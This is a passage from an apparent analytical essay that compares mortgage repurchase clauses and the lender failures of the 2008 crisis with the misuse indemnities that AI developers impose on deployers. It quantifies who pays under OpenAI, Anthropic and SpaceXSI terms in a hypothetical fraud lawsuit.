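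A later paper by Keys, Seru and Vig, *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (2012), found that subprime lenders had screened borrowers less strictly on information that they did not report to investors. Griffin gives the example of whether a borrower was self-employed. This is another gap in the clauses, because a seller that leaves out a fact has not misstated it. The buyer would have to show that the omission broke a broader promise, such as the one about underwriting standards.

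None of these studies compares loans sold with a repurchase clause to similar loans sold without one. They show that a great many bad loans were sold despite the clauses, but not how many more would have been sold without them.

### The case for shared optimism

Federal Reserve economists Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012) argue in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* that borrowers, lenders and investors all expected house prices to keep rising, and that their decisions were reasonable given that belief. They reject the popular story that finance insiders caused the crisis by deceiving borrowers and investors. Americans had traded mortgages for more than a century without much trouble, and low-documentation loans were not new, so neither practice can easily explain why lending went so wrong when it did. Insiders who knew the loans were bad would also be expected to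 get rid of them, but the mortgage intermediaries kept enough of the risk that their losses nearly brought down the financial system in 2008.

The paper also presents evidence against the claim that brokers lured borrowers with low initial payments that later jumped. Of the borrowers who lost their homes between 2007 and 2010, 84 percent were making the same monthly payment when they first fell behind as when the loan began.

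*Asset-Quality Misrepresentation as a Factor in the Financial Crisis* (Atlanta Fed, 2013), by the same economists, replies to an early version of the study by Piskorski and his colleagues. It cites a forecast that the investment bank Lehman Brothers published in August 2005. In the forecast's "meltdown" scenario, house prices fell 5 percent a year for three years and subprime bonds lost 17.1 percent. Prices actually fell twice as fast, and by 2013 the expected losses on bonds of that vintage were about 23 percent. Investors who read such forecasts knew what a slump would do to subprime loans but thought a slump unlikely. Investors who looked at past default rates on "owner-occupied" loans also did not need to believe the sellers, because those rates already reflected the usual number of false descriptions.

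The economists then calculate how far misreporting could have misled an investor who believed everything. They take the highest figures in the early version of the study, in which 15 percent of loans were misreported and those loans were 1.6 times as likely to default:

(0.85 × 1) + (0.15 × 1.6) = 1.09

An investor who expected 8 percent of loans to default should therefore have expected 8.72 percent. Actual defaults on subprime loans from 2006 were about 40 percentage points higher than expected, so by this calculation misreporting explains at most 0.72 of the 40 points.

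That ceiling is too low. The 1.6 ratio describes loans from the boom years, many of which defaulted in the crash, so it makes more sense to apply it to the default rate in the crash. If 48 percent of all loans defaulted, about 44 percent of the accurately described ones must have defaulted, and misreporting accounts for 4 points. With Griffin and Maturana's larger figures, misreporting accounts for about 9 points, although they measured delinquency rather than default. Either way, misreporting leaves most of the 40 points unexplained, and the fall in house prices is the obvious explanation for the rest.

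This view mostly clears the repurchase clauses of blame. Foote and his colleagues argue that intermediaries will willingly keep "skin in the game" (a share of the risk) if they expect rising prices to eliminate losses, and a duty to buy back bad loans is one way of keeping a share. If a $100 call to each applicant's employer would catch one false income in every hundred applications, each one caught would cost the lender $10,000. A lender that expects to lose less than that on each such loan, because the house will cover most of the debt, has no financial reason to make the calls, even if it must buy back every bad loan. Strict enforcement would therefore have changed little until lenders stopped expecting house prices to protect them. Similarly, an AI deployer that expects no serious misuse will readily sign an indemnity and spend little on prevention, even if the developer is determined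 to collect.

McCoy and Wachter accept part of this. They do not think better drafting would have been enough, and they want regulators to make lenders build up reserves during booms, when lenders see no need to. They disagree with Foote and his colleagues mainly about whether the clauses did harm by reassuring investors. McCoy and Wachter think they did, but the Lehman forecast counts against that view.

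Optimism explains the hidden second mortgages less well. A lender that expected no losses had little reason to hide a second mortgage unless it thought someone further along the chain would care. Investors' forecasts were accurate, but that does not mean investors could tell one seller from another. Griffin cites two studies in which bonds with more misreported loans did not pay higher yields. Investors may have allowed for the average amount of lying and still paid honest and dishonest sellers the same price, in which case honesty earned a seller nothing. The clauses should have corrected this by making sellers pay for false descriptions, but they did not because they were not enforced.

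In *Explaining the Housing Bubble*, Levitin and Wachter (2010) observe that from about 2003 lenders charged less for risk and lent more, even as the loans became riskier. They conclude that the supply of credit was growing faster than demand, and blame complex bonds whose risks investors could not judge. This pattern is good evidence against any theory that relies only on eager homebuyers. It is weaker evidence against Foote and his colleagues, since investors who were optimistic about house prices would also have lent more and charged less for risk.

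A second study, Griffin and Maturana's *Did dubious mortgage origination practices distort house prices?* (2016), challenges them more directly. In ZIP codes where the worst misreporters were most active, the rise in house prices between 2003 and 2006 was 75 percent larger than in other ZIP codes, and the fall that followed was 90 percent larger. Griffin and Maturana tested whether these lenders had gone where prices were already climbing, and concluded that the lending had pushed prices up. Other economists give more weight to speculation by buyers. If Griffin and Maturana are right, misreporting did more damage than its direct effect on defaults suggests, because the loans that the clauses failed to stop helped to raise prices, and rising prices made enforcement seem unnecessary.

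## Who paid when the loans defaulted

When house prices stopped rising, loan buyers began to use the repurchase rights they had neglected, but many of the firms that owed them money soon failed. McCoy and Wachter count more than 100 nonbank lenders, which had no customer deposits to lend, that failed in 2007. Frankel (2009) reports in *The risk of relying on reputational capital* that six subprime lenders filed for bankruptcy between December 2006 and April 2007. Fremont had made 92 warranties about each loan it sold to the SG companies. It stopped subprime lending in March 2007 after an order from the FDIC, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Early 2007*. American Home won its case against the broker MJR in 2008, but it had itself been in bankruptcy since August 2007.

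### How New Century ran out of money

New Century Financial, a California subprime lender, made or bought $2 billion of mortgages in 1997 and $56.1 billion in 2005. Most came through brokers, of whom it had approved nearly 50,000. It sold most of the loans to investment banks and promised to buy back any loan that breached its warranties or went into early payment default.

The company kept little money to honor this promise. In 2004 it became a real estate investment trust, which reduced its taxes but required it to pay out at least 90 percent of the income it earned as a trust. It also bought back its own shares. Its liquid assets fell from $987 million at the end of 2004 to $457 million in September 2006. Frankel, relying on the report of bankruptcy examiner Michael Missal, attributes the fall mainly to repurchases of defective loans.

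New Century bought back loans equal to 0.34 percent of its sales in 2004 and 1.35 percent in 2006. The real-estate news service Inman (2007) reported that it bought back $469.3 million of loans in the first nine months of 2006, up from $241 million a year earlier. The company paid the full principal for these loans and resold them at a discount. Frankel cites an estimate by the bank UBS that a rejected loan might sell for 20 percent less than its principal even if the borrower was still paying, while a second mortgage in default might sell for a small fraction of its principal.

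At the end of September 2006, New Century had set aside only $13.9 million for repurchased loans. It had bought back $150.9 million of loans in the previous three months, and selling just those at a 20 percent discount would have cost it about $30 million. The SEC (2009), the US securities regulator, alleged that New Century had hidden a huge backlog of repurchase demands and changed its accounting to avoid recording the expense. Three former officers settled without admitting or denying the allegations (Mortgage Daily). Missal also found that the company had cut its reserve while it was being "flooded with repurchase claims" (report quoted in National Mortgage News, *Probe faults New Century management*).

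Missal also found that the managers who ran lending had little reason to worry about returned loans. Their bonuses depended on how much they lent, and loan quality did not appear in the 2005 and 2006 rules for regional managers' pay. A repurchase clause can therefore make a company liable for bad loans without making its staff more careful. In a passage quoted by the Orange County Business Journal, Missal faulted the company for not "anticipating the inevitable requirement to repurchase an increasing number of bad loans."

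New Century also relied on short-term credit. It needed cash to make each loan and did not get the money back until it sold the loan, so it borrowed from banks under agreements called repos. In a repo, the bank buys a batch of mortgages and the lender agrees to buy them back soon afterwards for slightly more. This kind of repurchase repays a debt and has nothing to do with defective loans. If the mortgages lose value in the meantime, the bank can make a margin call, a demand for more cash or collateral.

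On February 7, 2007, New Century announced that it would have to correct its accounts for the first three quarters of 2006, because it had understated its losses on repurchased loans. Its funders responded with margin calls, and its loan buyers asked it to speed up repurchases. By early March it had received $150 million in margin calls and met $80 million of them, according to Inman's *New Century stops funding loans* (2007). It stopped taking loan applications on March 8.

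New Century Financial Corporation's funding contracts were linked, so a default with one lender could quickly lead others to declare a default too. The company's *Form 8-K* (2007), a notice to shareholders about the events of March 12, lists the lenders' demands. Barclays and State Street each declared a default partly because New Century had allegedly defaulted on its agreements with other firms. UBS demanded immediate repayment of about $1.5 billion. Guaranty Bank demanded $1.5 million by the next day because the mortgages securing its loan were no longer worth enough. By then, all the company's short-term lenders had stopped lending or given notice that they would, Mortgage Daily reported, and New Century owed about $8.4 billion under its financing agreements. It filed for bankruptcy on April 2, less than eight weeks after the accounting announcement, according to a timeline by the Center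 for Public Integrity (2009).

Repurchases drained New Century's cash, and the false accounts that concealed their cost then frightened its funders. The repurchases alone would probably have taken much longer to bring the company down. New Century owed $8.4 billion, so a fall of about 5.4 percent in the value of its collateral would have required as much cash as it had held the previous September. Frankel reproduces figures for a typical subprime lender, which in early 2006 could sell $100 of new loans for $102.50 and make 80 cents after all costs. A year later the same loans sold for $98.50 and the lender lost $5.60. Early payment defaults had raised its costs by $1.90, about 30 percent of the deterioration, and most of the rest came from the lower price. The same fall in price, about 3.9 percent, in New Century's collateral would have required roughly 70 percent of its September cash.

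The funders also had a stronger claim on New Century's remaining assets because they held mortgages as security, while a loan buyer with a put-back claim normally had only a promise to repurchase the loan. Several funders told New Century that they intended to sell the mortgages they held, according to New Century Financial Corporation's later *Form 8-K* (2007).

### The arithmetic of a thin lender

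A lender without New Century's funding troubles could still fail to pay. Suppose it has $10 million of capital and has sold $1 billion of mortgages. Buyers return 5 percent of them, and each returned loan is worth 40 percent less than the lender must pay for it:

$1 billion × 5% × 40% = $20 million

The lender can cover half of this loss, and its buyers bear the other $10 million.

Even this assumes the claims arrive slowly. The returned loans have a face value of $50 million, and the lender must pay face value for each loan before it can resell it. If its capital is all in cash, it can buy back $10 million of loans, sell them for $6 million, and use that money to buy back more. By repeating this until the money runs out, it can buy back $25 million of loans in total. If all the demands fall due on one day and no bank will lend against bad mortgages, it can buy back only $10 million.

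At a 40 percent loss on each loan, the lender survives as long as buyers return less than 2.5 percent of the loans it sold. New Century's 2006 rate of 1.35 percent would cost the lender $5.4 million. In a boom, buyers might return 0.5 percent of the loans at a loss of 10 percent each, which would cost only $500,000. A slump raises both the number of returned loans and the loss on each one. In this example, the number of returned loans rises tenfold and the loss on each rises fourfold, so the lender's bill rises fortyfold. A lender that set aside money based on its losses in the boom would have far too little.

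The threat of repurchase also deters a lender much less once it has sold enough bad loans. The owners can lose no more than their $10 million. If they already expect claims of $20 million, another bad loan costs them nothing and still earns a profit when they sell it. The same would be true of a thinly funded AI deployer that had promised to indemnify a developer.

### What Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac collected

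Larger lenders survived and paid repurchase claims for years. McCoy and Wachter report that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac collected $76.1 billion from more than 3,000 companies between January 2009 and the third quarter of 2015. In 2011, the rating agency Standard & Poor's had estimated the industry's total liability to the two companies at less than half that amount.

The two companies withdrew or stopped pursuing another $61.9 billion of demands, so they collected about 55 percent of the combined total. That percentage is only a rough measure of how well the clauses worked, because some of the abandoned demands may have concerned sound loans and others may have been valid claims against firms that could not pay. When the companies settled claims, they also accepted much less per loan, on average, than the full purchase price.

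Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could put pressure on a lender without going to court by threatening to stop buying its loans, which a lender that planned to stay in business could hardly risk. Their standard warranties also made lawsuits cheaper. The government had taken control of both companies in September 2008, and their regulator wanted to recover as much money for them as it could.

The regulator's suits over private mortgage bonds brought in another $18.2 billion by the end of 2014. Unlike repurchase claims, these suits accused banks of breaking securities law, and sometimes of fraud, when they sold bonds to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The regulator could therefore pursue those banks even if the lenders that had made the loans had gone out of business. By January 2016 it had settled with 16 of the 18 institutions it sued.

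The Justice Department had a stronger remedy for loans the government insured through the Federal Housing Administration (FHA). Lenders had to certify that these loans met FHA rules, and under the False Claims Act a lender that knowingly made a false certification could owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. The government recovered more than $5 billion from these and other housing-fraud cases between January 2009 and October 2015.

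However, the courts did not let the government treat every broken warranty as fraud. In 2016 a federal appeals court threw out a $1.27 billion penalty over loans that Countrywide, once the largest US mortgage lender, had sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The court held that even a deliberate breach of warranty was not fraud without evidence that the seller intended to deceive the buyer when it made the promise.

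### Why private investors found it harder

Investors holding at least 25 percent of a private mortgage bond issue typically had to vote to make the trustee demand repurchase of a bad loan, and they could sue only if the trustee then failed to act. A pension fund with 2 percent of an issue therefore had to find other investors to join it. Groups of investors did this, but it took time and money.

Investors then needed evidence, which was harder to find for most defects than for early payment defaults. To prove that an appraisal was inflated, they had to work out what the house had been worth several years earlier. Underwriting standards caused even more argument, because lenders could excuse a weakness in an application if the borrower had a compensating strength, such as large savings.

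Clayton, a firm that checked loans for investment banks, reviewed 911,039 of them between January 2006 and June 2007, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq. Just over half met the banks' guidelines at first. The banks accepted another 18 percent because of compensating factors and rejected 17 percent. They approved the remaining 11 percent by waiving a requirement or on condition that the lender fixed a problem. A loan that did not meet the guidelines at first might therefore still have complied with the contract, and a court would have to examine the file to find out.

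The article also sets out the sellers' best defense, which is that unemployment and falling house prices would have caused much the same losses even if every loan had met the stated standards, so the departures from those standards were not material. This defense is strong against a claim for damages, which depends on the loss that a false statement caused, but weaker against a repurchase demand, because the usual "materially and adversely" test did not depend on what had caused the default.

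Time limits were a further obstacle. In *ACE Securities v. DB Structured Products* (2015), New York's highest court held that the state's six-year limit for contract claims ran from the day of the sale. Many contracts set no final date for repurchase demands, and investors had often assumed that a seller committed a new breach whenever it refused to buy back a bad loan. DB Structured Products, a Deutsche Bank company, had made its warranties to a trust on March 28, 2006. Two investors sued on March 28, 2012, the last day of the limit, and the trustee later took over the case. The trustee argued that the six years had started when the seller failed to repurchase, but the court reasoned that repurchase was only the remedy for a breach that already existed on the day of the sale.

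The investors sued within six years but still lost, because their contract gave the seller 60 days from notice to cure a breach and 90 days to repurchase, and those periods had not ended. Investors in a similar trust therefore had to find the defects, gather their votes and send notice several months before the sixth anniversary of the sale. The rule gave sellers certainty, but it also protected sellers that kept defects hidden for six years.

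The clause that made repurchase the only remedy for a breach limited the insurer Ambac's claim against Countrywide and delayed payment for more than a decade, but it did not eliminate the liability. Ambac had guaranteed payments on Countrywide's mortgage bonds and tried to recover all its losses from the lender. New York's highest court ruled in 2018 that Ambac's claims over defective loans were limited to repurchase. Ambac could still recover for fraud, but only if it proved that it had reasonably relied on Countrywide's statements and that their falsity had caused its losses. Bank of America, which by then owned Countrywide, settled with Ambac in 2022 for $1.84 billion.

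### Banks that bought other lenders' promises

Bank of America acquired Countrywide in July 2008 and soon faced claims over loans that Countrywide had sold years earlier. In June 2011 it agreed to pay $8.5 billion to 530 trusts that held Countrywide loans. The loans had originally totaled $424 billion, so the payment was about 2 percent of the amount lent. Some investors objected that this was far too little, and a New York appeals court did not fully approve the settlement until 2015.

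Bank of America maintained that Countrywide was a separate company and that it was not responsible for Countrywide's debts. The trustee accepted the settlement partly because it doubted that Countrywide could have paid as much alone. The trusts would probably have received less if no bank had bought the company. In a separate settlement in January 2013, Bank of America paid Fannie Mae $3.6 billion in cash and bought back $6.75 billion of loans, most of them Countrywide's.

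JPMorgan Chase took on similar claims when it bought the investment bank Bear Stearns in 2008. In 2013 it agreed to pay $4.5 billion to trusts that it and Bear Stearns had set up. These takeovers happened to give investors a solvent company to pursue, and the buyer's shareholders paid for some loans that the buyer had not made.

Lehman Brothers collapsed without a rescue in September 2008. Trustees of about 400 mortgage trusts then claimed some $37 billion for loans they said it should have bought back, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York. The trustees later reduced their demand to $11.4 billion, and in 2018 the court valued the claims at $2.38 billion. This gave the trusts a share of whatever remained for Lehman's creditors, not a cash award of that amount.

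Lehman then passed some of its losses on to the smaller lenders whose loans it had bought and resold. It had settled with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac over those loans, and from 2014 it demanded reimbursement from the lenders. After ResCap, the mortgage company that General Motors' finance arm had built up, went bankrupt in 2012, the trust that took over its claims sued dozens of lenders for similar reimbursement.

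Mortgage buyers relied heavily on indemnities. The time limit for a breach of warranty claim usually starts on the day of the sale, but an indemnity claim often does not arise until the buyer has had to pay someone else. A small lender could therefore escape a repurchase demand because it came too late and still face an indemnity claim for the same loan. AI developers also rely on indemnities, so a deployer could face a claim long after the misuse that led to it.

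Winning these cases did not guarantee payment. In November 2018 a jury awarded the ResCap trust $28.7 million against Home Loan Center, a former subsidiary of the online loan marketplace LendingTree. Home Loan Center, which had sold its lending business in 2012, filed for bankruptcy in 2019, more than a decade after it made the loans.

### Tighter lending, thinner lenders and softer rules

The banks that had paid for past loans tightened their credit standards, and some cut back their FHA lending sharply. McCoy and Wachter cite an estimate that lenders would have made 5.2 million more mortgages between 2009 and 2014 under 2001 credit standards.

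Repurchase demands were only one possible reason for this. Banks also faced triple damages on FHA loans, higher capital requirements and a new federal duty to verify that borrowers could repay. The best evidence that repurchase demands mattered is a study by Hartman-Glaser and colleagues, which McCoy and Wachter also cite. The study linked tighter standards to changes in the probability of a repurchase request on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans, but it does not show how many of the 5.2 million missing mortgages were due to repurchase demands.

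The nonbank lenders that took over much of the banks' business had no old loans they might have to repurchase and little capital to lose on new ones, so the threat of repurchase worried them less than it worried large banks. McCoy and Wachter found no evidence that investors paid less for loans from sellers with less capital, even though those sellers were less able to keep a promise to repurchase.

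Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac made their clauses less severe. Under rules they announced in 2012, lenders no longer have to buy back most loans once the borrower has paid on time for 36 months, except in cases of fraud. If a borrower defaults after three years of payments because of a job loss, an error in the application probably wasn't the cause. In 2016 the two companies also agreed to let a neutral third party settle disputes over repurchase demands. The FHA's parent department changed its annual certificate in 2015 so that lenders vouch only for what they know after a reasonable investigation.

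In a further concession, Freddie Mac announced in late 2024 that lenders could pay a fee instead of buying back most defective loans whose borrowers were still paying. Like Fannie Mae's current policy of matching the remedy to the risk, this spares a small lender from finding several hundred thousand dollars at once because of a minor error. But the policy gives Freddie Mac no extra protection if borrowers stop paying after the lender has failed.

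## What AI developers' contracts say about misuse

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac softened their repurchase clauses after the crash, while OpenAI and Anthropic have made small changes that mostly make their terms stricter for deployers. Both developers require the deployer to hire and pay lawyers to defend them against certain lawsuits, and to pay if the developer loses. They differ on which lawsuits this covers, and the wording could decide who pays a claim of several million dollars.

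### Which lawsuits the deployer must cover

OpenAI's May 2025 agreement required a customer to cover any third party's lawsuit related to the customer's applications, its content, or use of the service that violated the agreement. An application is any product that connects to OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model. Content includes the model's inputs and outputs. If the software firm had built its letter-writing tool on an OpenAI model, it would have to cover any third party's lawsuit related to the tool, even if neither the firm nor its subscribers had broken a rule.

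OpenAI would have to show only that the lawsuit was related to the customer's product. As with an early payment default on a mortgage, it would not have to prove that anyone had lied.

OpenAI has since replaced this agreement with the January 2026 version that ConductAtlas holds, so the May 2025 wording may not be what a deployer signs today. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), a supplement updated on November 13, 2026, is more recent and overrides the main agreement if the two conflict. It makes customers who use OpenAI's agents, which can send messages and make purchases, responsible for what the agents do on their behalf. It also makes people who build and share a customized version of ChatGPT solely responsible for any output based on what they put into it.

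Under Anthropic's terms as they stood on November 23, 2026, the deployer must cover lawsuits related to inputs or other data that it or its users provide. It must also cover those related to use that violates the usage policy, the terms for particular services, or a short list of restrictions, such as the ban on reselling the service without approval. The deployer does not have to cover a lawsuit just because it relates to the deployer's product, so it may owe nothing if it and its users have kept to the rules.

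How much protection this gives depends on how broadly the words "related to" inputs are read. A language model produces nothing without an input, so Anthropic could argue that every complaint about an output is related to an input. The deployer could reasonably reply that this reading would make the separate trigger for policy violations almost pointless. The clause more naturally covers complaints about the data itself, such as a claim that a subscriber uploaded someone else's medical records. The deployer also warrants that it has the rights it needs to submit its inputs, which fits the narrower reading. An arbitrator would have to decide if the two companies could not agree.

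Under Anthropic's terms, neither Anthropic nor its customer has to indemnify the other to the extent that the underlying allegation arises from the other's own fraud, willful misconduct, violation of law or breach of the agreement. OpenAI's May 2025 indemnity clause has no such exclusion.

SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), which now sells businesses access to Grok, has the longest list of triggers. xAI was still selling that access in May 2026. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), updated on October 27, make the deployer cover lawsuits related to any product that combines Grok with the deployer's own software, even without a breach, as with OpenAI. The deployer must also cover claims that an output broke the law, to the extent that the claims would not have arisen without the particular prompts that it or its users wrote. If it chooses to have SpaceXSI keep no record of conversations,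 it must also cover claims that result from the deletion.

| | OpenAI, May 2025 | Anthropic, November 2026 | SpaceXSI, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the deployer pay when nobody broke a rule? | Yes, if the lawsuit is related to its product or content | Only if the lawsuit is related to inputs or other data | Yes, if the lawsuit is related to its product |
| Exclusion for the developer's own wrongdoing | None in the clause | Fraud, willful misconduct, violations of law and breach of the agreement | No general exclusion in the clause |
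| Responsibility for users | All activity under the deployer's account, including that of its product's users | All activity under the deployer's account | All acts and omissions of the deployer's users |
| Warranty about how the service performs | It matches the documentation in all material respects | None | It performs materially as documented |
| Liability cap | Payments in the previous 12 months | Fees in the previous 12 months | Fees in the previous 12 months |
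| Does the cap limit indemnities? | No | No | No |

### Vouching for users

Like a mortgage seller's warranties, a usage policy defines what counts as a breach. The main contract can also include some of these rules. For example, xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026), dated May 12, prohibited using the service to "deceive, mislead, scam, or impersonate any third parties." The subscriber who wrote to the retired teacher posing as her bank would clearly have broken that rule.

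Unlike most mortgage warranties, a usage policy governs what happens after the sale, and the developer can change it. Anthropic can change its terms, including the policy, on 30 days' notice, though not retroactively. A new prohibition therefore widens the range of lawsuits a deployer must pay for. Fannie Mae could similarly change its lenders' obligations by revising its guides. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, however, a business that had signed an order form could generally keep the policies in force at signing until it renewed, except where OpenAI had to change them to comply with the law or the business began using a new service.

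All three developers hold the deployer responsible for users it may know only by an email address and a credit card number. SpaceXSI goes further and requires the deployer to warrant that it has, and will keep, legally enforceable terms with those users that protect SpaceXSI at least as well as SpaceXSI's own terms do. If some of those users build products for users of their own, the deployer is also responsible for misuse by the users of those products, even though it has no contract with them.

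If its contracts did not match, a mortgage bank could be left with a loss it was unable to pass back. A deployer has the same problem if it owes SpaceXSI an indemnity for a subscriber's fraud but forgot to obtain one from the subscriber. SpaceXSI's requirement of matching terms makes this mistake less likely, but it does not ensure that the subscriber will pay. The deployer still owes SpaceXSI the full amount if the subscriber disappears.

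A reseller between the developer and the deployer does not necessarily add another link to this chain. A firm that uses Claude on Bedrock accepts Anthropic's own terms, so it indemnifies Anthropic directly, just as Fremont's mortgage warranties ran to both SG companies. Anthropic therefore does not have to claim through Amazon, but under these terms it is indemnified by the small software firm, not by Amazon. Any promises Amazon has made to Anthropic would be in a separate contract. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement also remained between the customer and OpenAI, even if the customer signed the order form with a reseller and paid the reseller.

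### What the developer promises in return

Anthropic gives no warranty about how well its models work. It warrants only that it has the authority to sign the agreement and that doing so doesn't break its corporate rules. The deployer must judge whether outputs suit its purposes and warn its users to check factual statements before relying on them.

OpenAI's May 2025 agreement gave customers ownership of the model's outputs but disclaimed responsibility for customer content, which included those outputs. A customer such as a software firm could sell the outputs, but OpenAI considered the firm responsible for them.

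SpaceXSI's performance warranty looks a little like a mortgage repurchase clause. If Grok does not work materially as documented and the deployer reports the fault within 30 days of discovering it, SpaceXSI must try to fix it or work around it. If SpaceXSI decides that this is impracticable, the deployer can end its subscription and get a refund, but only of prepaid fees for the remaining time. A deployer that had paid $120,000 for a year and left after nine months would get back $30,000, while a mortgage seller had to return the unpaid principal with interest. The warranty also excludes faults that result from outputs or from the deployer's own product. It would almost never help a deployer sued by victims of a scam.

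Under each developer's contract, neither the developer nor the deployer can normally owe the other more than 12 months of the deployer's fees, but this cap does not apply to indemnities. The deployer indemnifies the developer against misuse losses, so its liability for them has no limit. The developer's indemnity covers only intellectual-property claims. To recover a misuse loss from the developer, a deployer would have to show that the developer had broken some other promise, and the cap would normally limit the amount recovered.

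SpaceXSI also removes the cap on deployers' liability for violating its usage policy. Its terms therefore allow it to claim more than a year's fees for its own direct losses from a violation, even if no third party sues.

Mortgage sellers had more protection in this respect. The cost of repurchasing a loan depended on its balance, so a lender could calculate the most it might have to pay, and it got the loan back. The amount a deployer owes under an indemnity is unrelated to the price it paid, and it gets back nothing it can sell. Large judgments are presumably rare, but a small deployer has much less basis for estimating its worst case than a mortgage lender had.

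### A $5 million claim on paper

Suppose the software firm has paid the developer $200,000 in fees over the past year. Several of the firm's subscribers use the tool to impersonate banks. Their victims sue the developer and win $5 million after two years in court, and the developer spends another $500,000 on its defense. Assume that the usage policy forbids this fraud, that courts and arbitrators enforce the contracts as written, and that the firm has enough money to pay.

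Under OpenAI's May 2025 text, the firm owes $5.5 million, or 27.5 times its annual fees, because the lawsuit is related to its product. It owes the same amount whether it advertised the tool to swindlers or screened every subscriber.

Under Anthropic's text, the starting figure is the same if the firm advertised to swindlers, since the firm probably broke the policy itself. It is also the same if the firm did nothing wrong, because the indemnity covers violations by the deployer's users. The narrower clause therefore does not protect a careful deployer from dishonest customers, who are the usual source of misuse claims.

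The two texts differ more when nobody has broken the policy. Suppose the subscribers are honest debt collectors, but the model miscalculates what people owe, and those people overpay and sue the developer for the same $5 million. The firm still owes OpenAI the full amount. It owes Anthropic nothing if the arbitrator reads "related to" inputs narrowly, but could owe the full amount under a broad reading.

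| Who broke the usage policy? | The firm owes OpenAI (May 2025) | The firm owes Anthropic (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| The firm | $5.5 million | $5.5 million, less any share that arises from Anthropic's own wrongdoing |
| Only its subscribers | $5.5 million | $5.5 million, less any share that arises from Anthropic's own wrongdoing |
| Nobody | $5.5 million | Nothing on a narrow reading of "related to" inputs |

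The exclusion for Anthropic's own wrongdoing could change these figures a great deal. If an arbitrator decided that 40 percent of the victims' case arose from a violation of law by Anthropic, the firm would pay $3 million of the judgment and Anthropic would pay $2 million.

The exclusion does not mention negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, which is the most likely ground for such a lawsuit. If "violations of law" includes negligence, the exclusion removes most of what the indemnity seems to cover. Victims usually have to prove that Anthropic did something legally wrong to win a judgment against it, and that proof would also release the firm from its duty to indemnify Anthropic. The firm would mainly have to pay Anthropic's defense costs in lawsuits that Anthropic wins, and judgments in the rare cases where a company is liable without being at fault.

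If the phrase means only breaches of statutes and regulations, the firm must pay even when a court finds that Anthropic trained its model carelessly. This narrower reading seems somewhat more likely. Anthropic's terms expressly mention negligence in the clause about the liability cap, so the drafters could have mentioned it in the exclusion too. Many contracts also list negligence beside fraud and willful misconduct when the parties want to exclude it. Still, an arbitrator may be reluctant to make a small firm pay for a large developer's mistake unless the contract clearly requires it.

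The victims might sue the software firm instead, and win the same $5 million. The firm would then seek reimbursement from the developer. Under either contract, it would have to identify a promise that the developer had broken, and even then it could normally recover no more than $200,000, which is 4 percent of the judgment. OpenAI's cap does not apply to gross negligence or willful misconduct, but Anthropic's has no such exception. So on paper, the firm bears nearly all of the loss no matter whom the victims sue.

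A developer might hesitate to use its indemnity because, under all three contracts, the company that pays for the defense also controls it. Anthropic's terms let the deployer choose the lawyers and the strategy, although Anthropic can reject a settlement that requires it to admit wrongdoing or accept a continuing obligation. A developer facing a lawsuit that could set a precedent for the whole industry may not want its defense run by a customer worth $200,000 a year. It could pay for its own lawyers instead, but that would forfeit the indemnity or at least put it at risk. A loan buyer that demanded repurchase did not face this choice, because it returned the loan and asked for its money back.

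This is a reason to expect weak enforcement even if developers aren't trying to keep customers happy. If developers demand little money from deployers, leniency like that of mortgage buyers during the boom will be only one possible explanation. SpaceXSI may provide clearer evidence than the others because its contract sends disputes to the courts of Wichita County, Texas, where a lawsuit to collect an indemnity would normally leave a public record.

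### How the promises have changed

Anthropic's archived terms, effective May 1, 2024, contain almost the same indemnity as the 2026 version. The exclusions for Anthropic's own wrongdoing are the same, and the liability cap already left indemnities unlimited. The differences are small, and most of them make the deployer's promise wider:

- The 2024 clause covered claims related to prompts. The 2026 clause covers inputs and any other data that the deployer provides.
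- Unapproved resale is now one of the restrictions that trigger the indemnity if a deployer breaks them. The 2024 list did not mention resale.
- In 2024 a deployer had to make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that its users followed the policy. Now the users may use the service only in compliance with the policy, and the deployer is responsible for all activity under its account.
- Use in a country that Anthropic does not support was a trigger in 2024. Anthropic has since moved that rule to a separate policy, which the indemnity does not mention.

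The change about users' compliance matters most. Under the earlier terms, if Anthropic accused a deployer of breaching the agreement, a deployer that had screened its subscribers could have argued that it had made reasonable efforts. The indemnity would still have applied, because it already covered violations by users. The 2026 terms remove that defense, which brings them closer to the mortgage rule that a seller was liable for a false statement however carefully it had checked.

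OpenAI widened its indemnity clause too. Its *Business Terms* of November 2023 required customers to cover claims against OpenAI related to their applications, their inputs, or use that violated the agreement. By May 2025 the clause also included claims related to outputs. This changed little for deployers, who already had to cover claims about their products, but it mattered more to businesses whose own staff used the model. If an employee published a defamatory report that ChatGPT had written, the business now had to cover a lawsuit against OpenAI over the output, even if no application or breach was involved.

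The Grok terms have narrowed the deployer's duty to pay for its users' claims, but made its responsibility for those users more explicit. In May 2026, xAI's terms required the deployer to pay for any claim by one of its users, whatever the claim was about. SpaceXSI's October version covers a user's claim only if it fits one of the listed triggers, although one of these is still any claim related to the deployer's product. The April 2025 agreement (xAI, 2025) required a customer to "remain responsible" for each user, while SpaceXSI now makes the customer "fully responsible and liable" for everything its users do or fail to do.

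Some customers do not have to make this promise. A version of the agreement between OpenAI and US government buyers, approved on April 30, 2026, has the word "Reserved" where the customer's indemnity would be. The customer remains responsible for activity under its account but does not promise to pay for lawsuits against OpenAI. This version also adds exceptions to the liability cap, including one for injury or death caused by the seller's negligence.

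The government's contract is weak evidence about what a private company could negotiate. US law generally forbids federal agencies to make open-ended promises to pay, so OpenAI probably had to drop the indemnity to make the sale. Private customers have some room to bargain, because OpenAI's May 2025 agreement gives the order form priority over the standard terms, and Anthropic's terms allow amendments that both companies sign. A large bank may well have obtained a narrower indemnity, but a startup that clicks "I agree" almost certainly has not.

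The published terms of these three developers support the first of the five predictions, since they all make deployers responsible for their users' misuse as well as their own. The government's exemption is weak evidence against the prediction, because an exception for one buyer with a special legal position does not show that developers drop the term whenever a customer objects.

### The same promise in 86 products

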